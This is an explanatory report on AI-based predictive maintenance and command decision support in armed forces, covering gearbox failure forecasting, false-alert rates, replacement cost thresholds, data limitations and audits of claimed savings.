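# AI for Predictive Maintenance and Command Decision Support in Armed Forces: Reliability and Over-Reliance

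## What AI does in military maintenance and command

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast when equipment will fail and to help commanders decide what to do. A maintenance program may warn that a helicopter's gearbox has about 60 flying hours left. A command program may mark a building on a map as a probable enemy headquarters, or rank several plans for crossing a river. In both cases, a person decides whether to follow the software's recommendation and is responsible for the result. This report examines how reliable such recommendations are and whether people rely on them as much as they deserve.

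### Four ways to maintain a gearbox

A helicopter's main gearbox converts the fast rotation of the engines into the slower rotation of the rotor. Its gears, bearings and shafts wear with use, and if it seizes in flight the aircraft can crash. Maintainers can deal with this wear in four ways.

The simplest approach is reactive maintenance, in which mechanics repair a part only after it fails. American units sometimes call this "fly to fail". It suits a cabin lamp but not a gearbox. It can also cost more than it appears to. *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the example of a specialised part that fails in a remote place, where the service may have to pay to bring in both a replacement and people who can fit it.

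Under scheduled (or preventive) maintenance, mechanics replace or overhaul the gearbox after a fixed number of months or flying hours, whatever its condition. Engineers set that number cautiously, using reliability analysis and past failures. *Cost-Wise Readiness Enabled Through Condition Based Maintenance Plus (CBM+)* (Kennedy, Carter and Carter, 2015), a conference paper written inside the US Army's helicopter programme, shows the drawback of this caution. The main transmission of the AH-64D Apache attack helicopter originally ran for more than 2,000 hours between overhauls. In the late 1990s, after the primary and backup clutches that drive the aircraft's accessory systems wore out early, the Army cut their limit to 1,000 hours. These clutches sit inside the transmission and can only be replaced at a depot, a central repair works, so units had to remove the whole transmission every 1,000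 hours, whether or not the clutches showed any wear.

Condition-based maintenance means servicing equipment when measurements show it needs it. For example, sensors on a helicopter's gearbox record vibration, because a cracked tooth or a pitted bearing changes how the casing shakes, and mechanics act when a reading crosses a limit. The usual equipment for this is a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS), which can be crude. In Aviation Today's *HUMS Technology* (2012), Kip Freeman, a business director in the industry, described basic helicopter systems that use simple thresholds on a few characteristics to determine whether an aircraft can fly or needs maintenance.

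Predictive maintenance uses data to forecast when a part will fail, so that mechanics can repair or replace it beforehand. Suppose the vibration reading from an aircraft gearbox has climbed steadily over the last 40 flying hours. Software compares the climb with records from earlier gearboxes and estimates a remaining useful life of 60 hours, which is the operating time left before the gearbox no longer does its job. The unit can order a new gearbox now and fit it during a quiet week.

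Official definitions of condition-based and predictive maintenance overlap. The US Department of Defense's governing instruction, *Condition-Based Maintenance Plus for Materiel Maintenance* (2020), includes in condition-based maintenance an assessment of whether equipment will fail in some future period. GAO's definition of predictive maintenance is broader and covers any use of condition monitoring or historical data to anticipate maintenance needs, provided it reduces breakdowns or unnecessary scheduled work. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) applied a much stricter test, under which a service has fully implemented predictive maintenance only when it regularly replaces parts based on forecasts, outside trials.

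The Apache transmission falls between these definitions. The Army raised its limit to 1,250 hours in July 2011 and to 1,500 in April 2013, and Kennedy and colleagues credit condition monitoring with making the extensions possible. Over 6,000 flying hours, the 1,500-hour limit means four transmission changes instead of six. Monitoring data lengthened the interval, but the Army still changed transmissions at a fixed number of hours. GAO lists a similar adjustment to main rotor gearboxes on the Navy's H-1 helicopters among the successes of predictive maintenance, but it would not meet the Inspector General's test. A force that "uses predictive maintenance" may therefore be doing any of these things. It may not be using AI at all, since GAO notes that predictive maintenance does not always require it.

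### Staffs, courses of action and targets

The commander of a brigade or a corps cannot read every report or work out every detail of a plan, so a staff of officers does much of that work. Some track the enemy, while others track supplies or the state of the force's own units. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, a US Army office that collects lessons from exercises and operations, describes staff members who seek information in their field, assess how it affects draft plans and use it in their recommendations.

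A course of action is a candidate plan that the staff presents to its commander. A brigade ordered to cross a river might consider seizing the bridge at dawn or building a floating bridge upstream at night. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)*, a commercial guide to Army doctrine, describes a seven-step procedure in which the staff analyses the mission, develops and compares several courses of action, and turns the best into an order. The Marine Corps uses a similar process. According to the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, courses of action must differ from one another and address all the tasks, and the staff war-games them before the commander compares them and decides. War-gaming here means playing a plan through, move by move, against the enemy's likely responses.

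Strikes follow a procedure of their own. The targeting cycle is the sequence of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Doctrines divide it differently; Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condense several of them into four phases:

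1. Commanders set the overall goals.
2. Staffs identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack.
3. Forces find the target and attack it.
4. Analysts assess the effect.

In practice the phases overlap and loop back. The attack happens during execution, but the decision behind it may date from when someone added a name or a building to a target list.

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to gather data and produce assessments, recommendations or plans for a person to decide on. Blanchard and Bruun divide its functions into describing (flagging three vehicles in a day of drone video), forecasting (where an enemy column is likely to be tonight) and recommending (which target to strike or which course of action to take). One system may do any or all of these. Its output also depends on the user. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from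 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of an air defender, who needs a list of possible airborne threats and of the units free to intercept them. A logistics planner needs to know which units will probably run short of ammunition and how to resupply them.

Command decisions depend partly on maintenance forecasts. A staff planning an attack with twelve helicopters has to know how many will be fit to fly. GAO describes a large US Army experiment in 2020 that transferred data from ground combat vehicles to command networks, with the aim of using alerts about the vehicles' condition in planning. Once a force plans with such data, a wrong forecast about gearboxes can lead it to choose a bad course of action.

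### Advising and firing

Decision support differs from autonomous weapons, though public debate often confuses the two. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it can identify, select and attack targets without further human action, although a person may supervise it and may be able to stop it. Autonomous weapons don't have to use AI, and some experts count landmines among them. With decision support, Blanchard and Bruun point out, software that marks a civilian as a combatant leads to harm only if a person accepts the identification and acts on it.

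The same equipment can fall on either side of this line. Patriot, an American air defence missile system, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. The mode depends on how the unit has set up the launcher and what its orders allow. Even in manual mode, the operator's decision can become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants.

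### From written rules to learned models

Military software that recommends or takes actions predates the current interest in AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace it to the air defence systems of the 1980s, Patriot on land and Aegis on warships. Both included expert systems, which are programs that apply rules people wrote in advance. For example, a rule might be to treat any object with a certain speed, height and heading as an incoming missile. Operators could already set these systems to engage targets automatically.

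Health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS) for helicopters developed separately. They began on aircraft that served the oil and gas industry and then spread to military fleets. The U.S. Army's *Research continues to advance helicopter maintenance* reports that much of the early research was British. In it, Ken Pipe, a British engineer with long experience in the field, estimates that about 80 per cent of the technology came from Ministry of Defence work.

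In a November 2002 memorandum, the Pentagon adopted predictive maintenance as an interim policy and directed the services to develop the technology and reduce unscheduled repairs. Three years later, the Army began installing sensors on the Apache. In December 2007, the Department of Defense issued a formal instruction, *DoDI 4151.22* (2007), based on maintenance "performed on evidence of need". It applied to new weapon systems and, where feasible and beneficial, to those already in service. In 2022, GAO still described progress as limited.

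A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than written rules. Engineers give it past cases, such as vibration recordings from gearboxes that later failed and others that did not, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the known results. The model can then classify new recordings, though it may do badly when they are unlike the examples.

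The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to apply such models to drone video, which the military was collecting faster than analysts could watch. Maven Smart System, a decision support system that US commands now use widely, takes its name from the project. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite Delta in Ukraine, Gospel and Lavender in Israel, and Chinese experiments as examples from other countries.

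Some newer systems include a large language model, a machine-learning model that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. After further training to follow instructions, it can summarise intelligence reports or draft a course of action in ordinary prose. The text it writes can be fluent and confident even when the content is false.

### How the two uses differ

Errors in gearbox forecasts usually come to light. If the software missed a fault, later readings get worse or the part fails. If it raised a false alarm, mechanics open the gearbox and find nothing wrong. Kennedy and colleagues report that the Army used such teardown inspections to refine its Apache algorithms. But when mechanics remove a part before it fails, they never learn when it would have failed. GAO recounts a case in which sensors on an Apache detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed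 within a few hours. The responsible Army commander said the warning may have saved two lives, but nobody can now confirm whether it did. Errors in command are even harder to see. Wreckage does not always show who was in a building, and a commander who picks one course of action never finds out how the alternatives would have turned out.

Command systems also face an enemy that tries to deceive them. An opposing army uses decoys, camouflage and false radio traffic, and may corrupt the data that a model depends on. It also changes how it hides its vehicles, so a model that recognised them well last month can do poorly this month, and a test on last month's images would not reveal the decline. Maintenance models are less exposed because parts wear by the same physics whatever the enemy does. However, someone could tamper with the networks that carry the sensor readings, so the Department of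 Defense requires cybersecurity measures for them.

Mechanics also have the advantage of time to check the AI's output, since they can take another vibration reading or inspect the part before the next flight. In command, the time available varies. The US procedure for planning a day's air sorties takes 72 hours, which leaves time for a second look, while an air defence crew facing a missile may have seconds. But armed forces buy decision support largely to go faster. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that advanced AI could cut to seconds some work that once took his forces hours or even days. Blanchard and Bruun see a risk in this speed, because more attacks can happen before better information about the target arrives.

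A needless gearbox change costs money and keeps a helicopter on the ground, but a missed fault can destroy the helicopter and kill its crew. Maintainers can therefore ground the aircraft when in doubt, although in war this can also do harm if the helicopter was needed to carry the wounded. A commander often has no cautious option, because striking on a false alarm may kill civilians or friendly troops, and holding fire against a real threat may kill the commander's own troops. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall two mistakes from before Project Maven that killed people who had no part in the decision: NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

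## How a failure forecast is made and when it is worth acting on

Suppose an army has 1,000 helicopter gearboxes in service and 10 of them will fail in the next 50 flight hours, but nobody knows which. Forecasting software has to identify those 10 early enough for mechanics to replace them, without sending too many sound gearboxes to the workshop. "Fail" here means that a gearbox reaches a limit beyond which the unit may not fly it, such as a maximum vibration level, even if it has not broken. PHM Challenge (2008), a blog by the organisers of a forecasting competition, uses the word in the same sense and compares such a failure to a car tyre reaching its wear bars.

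### From vibration readings to a health indicator

The software needs sensor readings and repair records. A sensor shows how a gearbox vibrated at 900 hours, but only the repair record shows that it failed at 960. Engineers can combine the two to label each reading with the hours the gearbox had left, then train a model on the labelled readings.

Raw readings are a poor guide to wear because they also change with how the aircraft is flying. Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026), in *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, studied compressors that supply cabin air on airliners. As the blades erode, the compressor's surge margin shrinks, which is the distance between its working point and the point where its airflow becomes unstable. But the margin changes about as much between climb and descent as it does over thousands of hours of wear, so a single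 reading is almost useless for judging a compressor's condition.

Engineers deal with this by processing the readings into features, quantities that track wear more closely. Zhang and colleagues first scored every sensor across the fleet, giving half the weight to how closely its readings followed accumulated flight hours, and surge margin scored clearly highest. They then kept only the readings taken at high compressor speed and averaged them over blocks of flight hours. Compressors in different positions on an aircraft start from different levels, so the team measured each compressor's decline from its own starting level. For a gearbox, the equivalent would be to keep only vibration recorded in steady cruise, average it over several flights and subtract the vibration the same gearbox produced when new.

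A health indicator combines the features into one number, often scaled so that 1 means new and 0 means failed. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, by Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, describes the simulation behind the most widely used engine data. In that simulation, the indicator at any moment is the smallest of several operating margins, so an engine with one bad margin counts as unhealthy even if the others are good.

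Some methods forecast directly from sensor readings, without using the indicator. Others keep a library of earlier parts, find those whose histories most resemble the current part's, and combine their lifetimes. *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014) reports that a library method won the 2008 competition. It adds that such methods are easy to update, since engineers only have to add each new history to the library.

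### The hazard rate and remaining useful life

The output can be a probability that the part will fail within a set period, or an estimate of its remaining useful life.

The probability rests on the hazard rate, which is the rate at which parts fail at a given age among those that have survived to that age. If f(t) is the rate at which the original parts fail at age t, and S(t) is the share still working at that age, the hazard rate is

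h(t) = f(t) / S(t).

The division by S(t) matters because few gearboxes fail at 3,000 hours if few last that long, but those that reach 3,000 hours may be very likely to fail soon. If the hazard rate h stays roughly constant over the next w hours, the probability of failure in that time is 1 − e^(−hw). In the example fleet, 1 per cent of gearboxes fail in 50 hours, which gives an average hazard rate of about 0.0002 per hour, or one failure for every 5,000 hours of gearbox operation.

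If a part's hazard rate does not rise with age or wear, there is no reason to replace it while it still works, because a new one would be just as likely to fail. Early replacement makes sense for gearboxes because wear raises their hazard rate. Sensor data can also distinguish between gearboxes of the same age, one of which may have a cracked gear tooth.

*Metrics for Evaluating Performance of Prognostic Techniques* (Saxena, Celaya and colleagues, 2008) defines the end of a part's remaining useful life as the point when its health falls below a set failure threshold. The simplest estimate extends the recent trend. If a gearbox's health indicator has dropped from 0.5 to 0.3 over the last 40 flight hours, it is losing 0.005 an hour and at that rate will reach zero in another 60 hours.

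That figure assumes the helicopter keeps flying as it has. The definition includes an expected pattern of future use, and if heavier loads double the rate of wear, the 60 hours become 30. Peacetime flying may therefore be a poor basis for forecasts in war, even if the sensors and the model work perfectly.

### Why late forecasts lose more points

When developers compare forecasts of remaining useful life by simple average error, they treat early and late forecasts alike, but the two affect maintainers very differently. If software predicts 60 more hours for a gearbox that has 90, the unit loses 30 hours of use by replacing it early. If the gearbox has only 30, it reaches its limit in service, perhaps far from a spare. Saxena, Celaya and colleagues note that a forecast late by more than a critical margin is no better than none, since the failure happens anyway.

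The 2008 competition built this difference into its scoring. NASA supplied sensor records from simulated turbofans, the type of jet engine used on airliners, which it had generated with a program called C-MAPSS. Entrants had to estimate how many operating cycles each engine had left. With d as the estimated life minus the actual life, the penalty for each engine was

- e^(−d/13) − 1 if the forecast was early (d below zero);
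- e^(d/10) − 1 if it was late (d above zero).

The organisers added up the penalties, and the lowest total won. Dividing by 10 instead of 13 makes the penalty for late forecasts grow faster:

| Size of error | Penalty if early | Penalty if late |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cycles | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 30 cycles | 9.1 | 19.1 |
| 50 cycles | 45.8 | 147.4 |

Because the penalties grow exponentially, a few very late forecasts can outweigh all the others. Wang, Ragab and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, tested models on simulated engines that differed from those used in training. In one test, the typical error was 51 cycles and the average penalty was 176. In another, the typical error was only slightly larger, at 61 cycles, but the average penalty was almost 36,000.

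The rule also rewards deliberately pessimistic forecasts. Ramasso and Saxena report that the winning team capped its estimates of remaining life to reduce the risk of late penalties. The organisers had changed the mix of remaining lives in the final test partly to catch teams that relied on such caps. Even so, about 65 per cent of the winning entry's forecasts in that test were early and 32 per cent were late. The tenth-placed entry had roughly the opposite balance and finished behind two entries with larger mean squared errors.

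A forecast can score well under this rule and still not suit a particular force. The constants 13 and 10 penalise a ten-cycle error about one and a half times as heavily when the forecast is late as when it is early, but a failure in service may cost many times as much as an early replacement. In their general version of the rule, Saxena, Celaya and colleagues let users choose the constants.

### Why most alerts can be false

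Many maintenance decisions need only a yes or no: will this gearbox fail within the next 50 hours? Suppose a model answers that question for all 1,000 gearboxes. It catches 8 of the 10 that will fail, and it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 990 sound ones, which is about 50. The expected numbers are:

| | Will fail | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 49.5 | 57.5 |
| No alert | 2 | 940.5 | 942.5 |

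Only 8 of the 57.5 alerts, or about 14 per cent, are true. The model catches 80 per cent of the failures and is right about almost 95 per cent of the gearboxes. But a program that never raised an alert would be right about 99 per cent of them, so overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure when failures are rare.

The share of true alerts depends on the base rate b (here 1 per cent), the detection rate s (80 per cent) and the false-alarm rate a (5 per cent):

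share of true alerts = bs / (bs + (1 − b)a).

If engineers can cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent and still catch 8 failures, the model wrongly flags only about 5 sound gearboxes, and the share of alerts that are correct rises to about 62 per cent. A stricter alert threshold would probably not achieve this, because it usually misses more real faults too. The improvement has to come from better sensors, features or models.

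A higher base rate has a similar effect. If 100 of the 1,000 gearboxes were about to fail, the original model would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag 45 healthy ones, so 64 per cent of its alerts would be true. The same software can therefore produce mostly false alerts on a young fleet and mostly true ones on a worn-out fleet.

GAO reports one airline's claim that more than 95 per cent of its predictive maintenance prompts are valid. To reach that share in the gearbox example while still catching 8 failures, a model could wrongly flag at most about 0.04 per cent of the sound gearboxes, which is less than one gearbox. The airline may have excellent software or a higher base rate of failure. It may also count a prompt as valid whenever mechanics find a fault, whether or not the part would have failed soon.

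### When to replace the gearbox

An alert with a 14 per cent chance of being true can still be worth acting on. Let P be the cost of a planned gearbox replacement and F the full cost of a failure in service, including the new gearbox, the recovery of the helicopter and the lost mission. Let p be the probability that the gearbox fails within the next 50 hours.

1. Replacing it now costs P.
2. Leaving it in place costs F if it fails and nothing if it survives, so the expected cost is p × F.
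3. Replacement is cheaper when P is less than p × F, which means when p is greater than P / F.

So the unit should replace the gearbox if the probability of failure exceeds the cost of planned replacement divided by the cost of failure in service. If a failure costs ten times as much as a planned replacement, the threshold is 10 per cent, and an alert that puts the probability of failure at 14 per cent justifies replacement. If a failure costs five times as much, the threshold is 20 per cent, and the unit should leave the gearbox alone.

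The totals for the whole fleet agree. Taking the cost of one planned replacement as 1:

| Policy | Total if a failure costs 10 | Total if a failure costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore alerts, 10 failures | 100 | 50 |
| Act on alerts, 5% false-alarm rate, 2 failures | 77.5 | 67.5 |
| Act on alerts, 0.5% false-alarm rate, 2 failures | 33 | 23 |

At a ratio of 1 to 5, acting on every alert from the poorer model costs more than having no model. The better model saves money at either ratio.

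The rule leaves out a lot. It covers only two choices, replacing a gearbox or leaving it in place, but mechanics can often inspect the gearbox before deciding. Suppose an inspection costs a fifth as much as a planned replacement and always gives the right answer. Inspecting every flagged gearbox and replacing only the bad ones would then cost 0.2 + 0.14 = 0.34 per alert, compared with 1 for replacing them all and 0.7 for leaving them all in place (at a ratio of 1 to 5). An inspection can therefore be worthwhile even when an alert doesn't justify replacing the gearbox outright.

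The rule also assumes that a new gearbox will not fail and that an old one that survives the next 50 hours will never need replacing. But a new gearbox can have defects, and mechanics can make mistakes when they fit it, so p should be the reduction in the probability of failure that replacement brings. An old gearbox that survives will still need replacing one day, so if its scheduled overhaul is close, replacing it now wastes little, and a lower probability would justify the work.

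The consequences of acting on an alert also change with the unit's situation. If the unit has 20 spare gearboxes and 57 alerts, it can't follow the rule and has to rank the alerts by risk. Grounding a helicopter matters little if it would otherwise sit idle, but the same helicopter may be essential on the night of an evacuation.

The rule works least well for failures that kill people. Suppose a gearbox failure costs 1,000 times as much as a planned replacement, because it often brings the helicopter down. The threshold for replacement then falls to a 0.1 per cent probability of failure. Even the 942 gearboxes without an alert exceed it, since 2 of them will fail, or about 0.2 per cent. Under the rule, the army would therefore replace every gearbox in the fleet. A forecast this weak can't make such a part safe by itself. The army would still need other protection, such as overhauls after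 a fixed number of flying hours or a separate warning device in the cockpit.

### How much confidence a forecast deserves

To apply the rule to an estimate of remaining useful life, a unit also needs to know how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the software estimates that a gearbox has 60 hours left, and a failure costs five times as much as a planned replacement, so the unit should replace the gearbox if the probability of failure is above 20 per cent. If the software's errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 8 hours, the probability of failure within 50 hours is about 11 per cent and the unit should wait. With a standard deviation of 20 hours, the probability is about 31 per cent and the unit should replace the gearbox.

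In recent work, researchers therefore try to forecast the uncertainty along with the remaining life. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator* (Thil, Read and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, so two gearboxes with identical readings can still last for different times. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of relevant examples and shrinks as engineers add more. The team, which included a researcher at a unit of the French engine maker Safran, found that forecasts on the C-MAPSS data were more accurate when the two were separated and used as extra signs of an engine's health.

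Stated uncertainty is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that 95 per cent intervals contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (Sharma, 2025) reports coverage of 93.5 to 95.2 per cent on simulated engines. The model learns aleatoric uncertainty, which is the noise in its training data. This does not show whether a new engine is unlike any in that data, so coverage may be worse on a different fleet.

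Zhang and colleagues used data from real compressors. Their 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 93.2, 97.1 and 94.8 per cent of the checks on three test units. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because successive checks on the same compressor are not independent. The width of the intervals also matters, since one from zero to 10,000 hours would almost always contain the true value but would almost never be useful. Their intervals were wide early in a compressor's life and narrowed towards its removal, when planners most need precision. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing a compressor when the lower end of the interval reaches a safety limit, rather than waiting for the central estimate to reach it.

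A force can check probabilities in the same way. Of the gearboxes the software gives a 14 per cent chance of failing, about 14 per cent should fail. But this check is weak when there are few gearboxes. Among 57 of them, the expected number of failures is 8, and chance alone could easily produce any number from 3 to 13.

### From simulated engines to real fleets

Much of the published research relies on simulated engines because records of real failures are hard to get. Ramasso and Saxena counted more than 7,000 downloads of NASA's simulated engine data in about five years. The older C-MAPSS data reduce each flight to one snapshot of the sensors, according to *CruiseBench* (2026). A newer version, N-CMAPSS, uses recorded flight profiles to simulate whole flights with climb, cruise and descent. Its engines still degrade quickly and never undergo maintenance, according to *A Machine Learning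 Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation* (2026). A real engine's readings can jump after a repair, and a model trained on data without repairs has no examples of this.

Military studies use the same data. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a paper on combat aircraft engines, builds its baseline on the simplest C-MAPSS set, in which a simulated commercial engine has one type of fault and flies in one operating condition. It then applies "combat stress multipliers" to the simulation to represent aggressive manoeuvres. This can show how the model's forecasts respond to assumed stresses, but not whether real combat flying wears an engine that way. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025) notes that even very detailed simulations can't reproduce all the variability of real machines.

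Engineers try to deal with such gaps through domain adaptation, in which they train a model on a fleet with many known failures, then adjust it with readings from a new fleet whose failure dates they don't have. One common method trains a classifier to identify which fleet a set of processed readings came from, and keeps changing the processing until the classifier can no longer identify the fleet. Ideally, the processed readings then contain only the signs of wear that both fleets share.

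Wang and colleagues compared eight adaptation methods on transfers between C-MAPSS sets. Without adaptation, the typical error averaged 36.4 cycles over 12 transfers, and the best method reduced it to 21.9. But in one N-CMAPSS transfer, the unadapted model had an error of 9.4 cycles, and all eight methods made it worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two sets were already very similar, or that the methods matched noise in the new data. Every transfer was from one set of simulated engines to another, so these results don't establish how well a model would move from a simulator to a real fleet.

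The compressor study gives a better idea of how well a model trained on one real aircraft works on another. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on two compressors from one airliner, which had lasted about 6,300 and 6,900 flight hours. The model's average error was 128 hours on a compressor that lasted 6,600 hours in a matching position on another aircraft, but 1,952 hours on one that lasted 11,300 hours and came from both a different aircraft and a different position.

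The model used hours flown to help judge how far a compressor was through its life, which made its forecast inaccurate when a compressor lasted much longer than the two in the training data. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by estimating each compressor's lifespan from the early decline in its surge margin. That reduced the error from 1,952 to 1,149 hours, and a different statistical model reduced it to 761.

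They then made a forecast for each of the 18 compressors in their data, training on the other 17 each time. The average error was 412 hours. Nine compressors had errors below 200 hours, but four had errors between 877 and 1,283. In three of those four, the early readings showed no steady decline. Software could detect this in the first fifth of the readings and mark the forecast as doubtful before anyone relied on it.

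Forecasts would be even less accurate in service than in these tests. The model predicts the fraction of life remaining, and Zhang and colleagues converted that fraction into hours using each test compressor's actual lifespan, which nobody knows in advance. For one compressor that lasted 9,665 hours, their early estimate of its lifespan was 21 per cent too high. When the compressor had half its life left, a maintainer using that estimate would have expected about 1,000 hours too many, even if the model had predicted the fraction exactly.

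Changed conditions can also make forecasts less reliable within a single fleet. Suppose the better gearbox model, with its 0.5 per cent false-alarm rate, was trained on data from helicopters in a mild climate. The army then sends those helicopters to a desert, where heat and sand change the way healthy gearboxes vibrate. If the false-alarm rate rises to 5 per cent and everything else stays the same, the share of true alerts falls from 62 to 14 per cent. New parts can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues note that a new engine variant may wear differently because of changes in its design or materials.

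### Few failures, wrong records and missing proof

The gearbox model catches 8 failures out of 10, but ten cases are too few to estimate its detection rate precisely. If a test gave this result, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 44 to 97 per cent. Collecting 100 failures would take about 500,000 hours of gearbox operation. Even then, some would involve cracked teeth and others worn bearings, leaving far fewer examples of each.

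Errors in repair records do more damage when failures are rare. Suppose mechanics record 1 per cent of the 990 sound gearboxes as failures, perhaps by entering the wrong code when they remove a gearbox to reach another part. That adds about 10 false failures to the 10 real ones, so about half the recorded failures in the training data are false. A wrong failure date also does harm, because it gives every earlier reading from that gearbox the wrong remaining life.

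Good maintenance makes the shortage of failure data worse, because replacing a part early removes the evidence that it would have failed. If the army acts on all 57 alerts, it removes the 8 gearboxes that were about to fail along with about 50 sound ones. The records for those 50 flight hours then contain only the two failures that the model missed. Someone who looked only at what happened after alerts would find no failures and might conclude that every alert was false.

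The gap also affects the next version of the model. If engineers record all the replaced gearboxes as sound, they teach the model that the vibration of a failing gearbox is harmless. If they record them all as failures, they add about 50 false failures to the training data.

Statisticians call a record censored when it doesn't contain the full outcome. In *SurvLoss*, Rahat and Kharazian describe such records as ubiquitous in industry and propose a way to train neural networks on them. The general idea is to use the partial information in each record. If mechanics removed a working gearbox at 900 hours, it would have lasted longer than that, so a forecast of 700 hours was wrong and a forecast of 1,000 may have been right. However, standard methods assume that a part's removal had nothing to do with how soon it would have failed. Predictive maintenance breaks this assumption by design because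 it removes the parts that seem closest to failure.

The problem also affects data that researchers describe as complete. Zhang and colleagues call their 18 compressor histories "run-to-failure" records, but all 18 ended in planned removals. Their model therefore learned to forecast when maintainers would remove a compressor, which may have been long before it would have failed. Inspecting a removed part can reveal a crack, but not how many more hours the part would have lasted. To find that out, engineers would have to run some worn gearboxes on a test stand until they fail.

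## What predictive maintenance has delivered and how its errors are caught

The US armed services credit predictive maintenance with hundreds of millions of dollars in savings and several averted accidents. Almost all of these figures are the services' own estimates. GAO collected many of them in its December 2022 audit of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force.

### Twenty years of pilot projects

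GAO found pilot projects on aircraft, ships and vehicles, but no service regularly replaced parts based on forecasts. The Army had fitted sensors to all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters and at least 65 per cent of its Chinooks, but it did not routinely use the data to replace parts or postpone scheduled work. Some Army officials still regarded the approach as somewhat experimental. The Marine Corps began a trial on 20 wheeled vehicles in 2020. The Navy had tested a crew's response to forecasts on only one ship, the destroyer USS Mason. The Air Force began its efforts in 2016 and started using predictive maintenance on a few components of the KC-135 refuelling tanker in 2019.

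GAO made 16 recommendations, four for each service. GAO's notes on their status, which run to January 2026, list nine as implemented and seven as open:

| Recommendation | Army | Marine Corps | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one body in charge | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Write an implementation plan | Done | Open | Done | Done |
| Set metrics and goals | Open | Open | Done | Open |
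| Monitor and report results | Open | Open | Done | Open |

Six of the seven open recommendations concern measuring results, and only the Navy has acted on these. It now tracks scheduled and unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures, and in April 2025 it issued guidance on reporting its metrics every year. The Army told GAO that its metrics might be ready in 2027. The Air Force had expected to finish its metrics by December 2025 but had sent GAO no update by January.

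The Air Force has expanded its predictive maintenance programme from 7 to 16 platforms, according to AviationPros' *How the United States Air Force is Integrating RFID and CBM+*. Its main software is the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA), which uses AI to turn logistics data into maintenance alerts. Hardin reports in *Rapid Sustainment Office's CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit* that the Air Force has made PANDA its official system for predictive maintenance. On its *PANDA* page, the U.S. Air Force claims that the system saves thousands of maintenance hours every year. That figure is modest for a whole air force, since GAO reports that one Army transport company in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in a year by adjusting the intervals for jobs such as oil changes.

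### What the claimed savings compare

Each service measured its own programme, and GAO repeated the figures without a comparison group for any of them:

| Equipment | Claimed gain | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Army Black Hawk helicopters | $215 million and 5,324 maintenance hours | Six years |
| Marine Corps amphibious assault vehicles | 32% less down time, 69% fewer maintenance hours, 6% more availability | 18 months |
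| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | $100 million from changed maintenance intervals | Five years |
| Navy F/A-18 fighters and related jets | About 80% fewer physiological episodes | After 2019 |
| Eight Air Force C-5 cargo aircraft | $1.2 million and 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance | Under two years |
| Ten Air Force B-1 bombers | $5 million | Two years |

Most of the dollar figures are "cost avoidance", meaning money that officials believe they would otherwise have spent. Saved labour can explain little of it, because the Black Hawk figure is about $40,000 for every maintenance hour saved and the C-5 figure about $14,000. Most of the money must therefore represent parts, damage or lost flying that the Army and Air Force think they avoided, and the amount depends on their assumptions about what would have failed.

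The Marine Corps and F/A-18 figures appear to compare results before and after the change. Physiological episodes, in which a pilot's performance suffers because of problems such as too little oxygen or a loss of cabin pressure, rose on the Navy's jets from 13 in fiscal year 2010 to 165 in 2017. In 2019 the Navy introduced software called the Hornet Health Assessment and Readiness Tool, and it reports that episodes then fell by about 80 per cent. The software may well have helped, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from those of other repairs and changes made in the same years. The Navy also sped up its use of predictive maintenance because the problem was getting worse, and an unusually high number often falls anyway.

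The evidence is stronger when mechanics open a machine and find the fault. On one Marine Corps truck, monitoring equipment revealed a fault that should have turned on a dashboard warning light but hadn't. The Navy and Marine Corps found contaminated and cracked bearings on H-1 helicopters, but the claim that replacing the parts avoided 29 emergency landings is an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Army aviation officials told GAO that they could show examples of success but lacked the data to prove that predictive maintenance had improved readiness.

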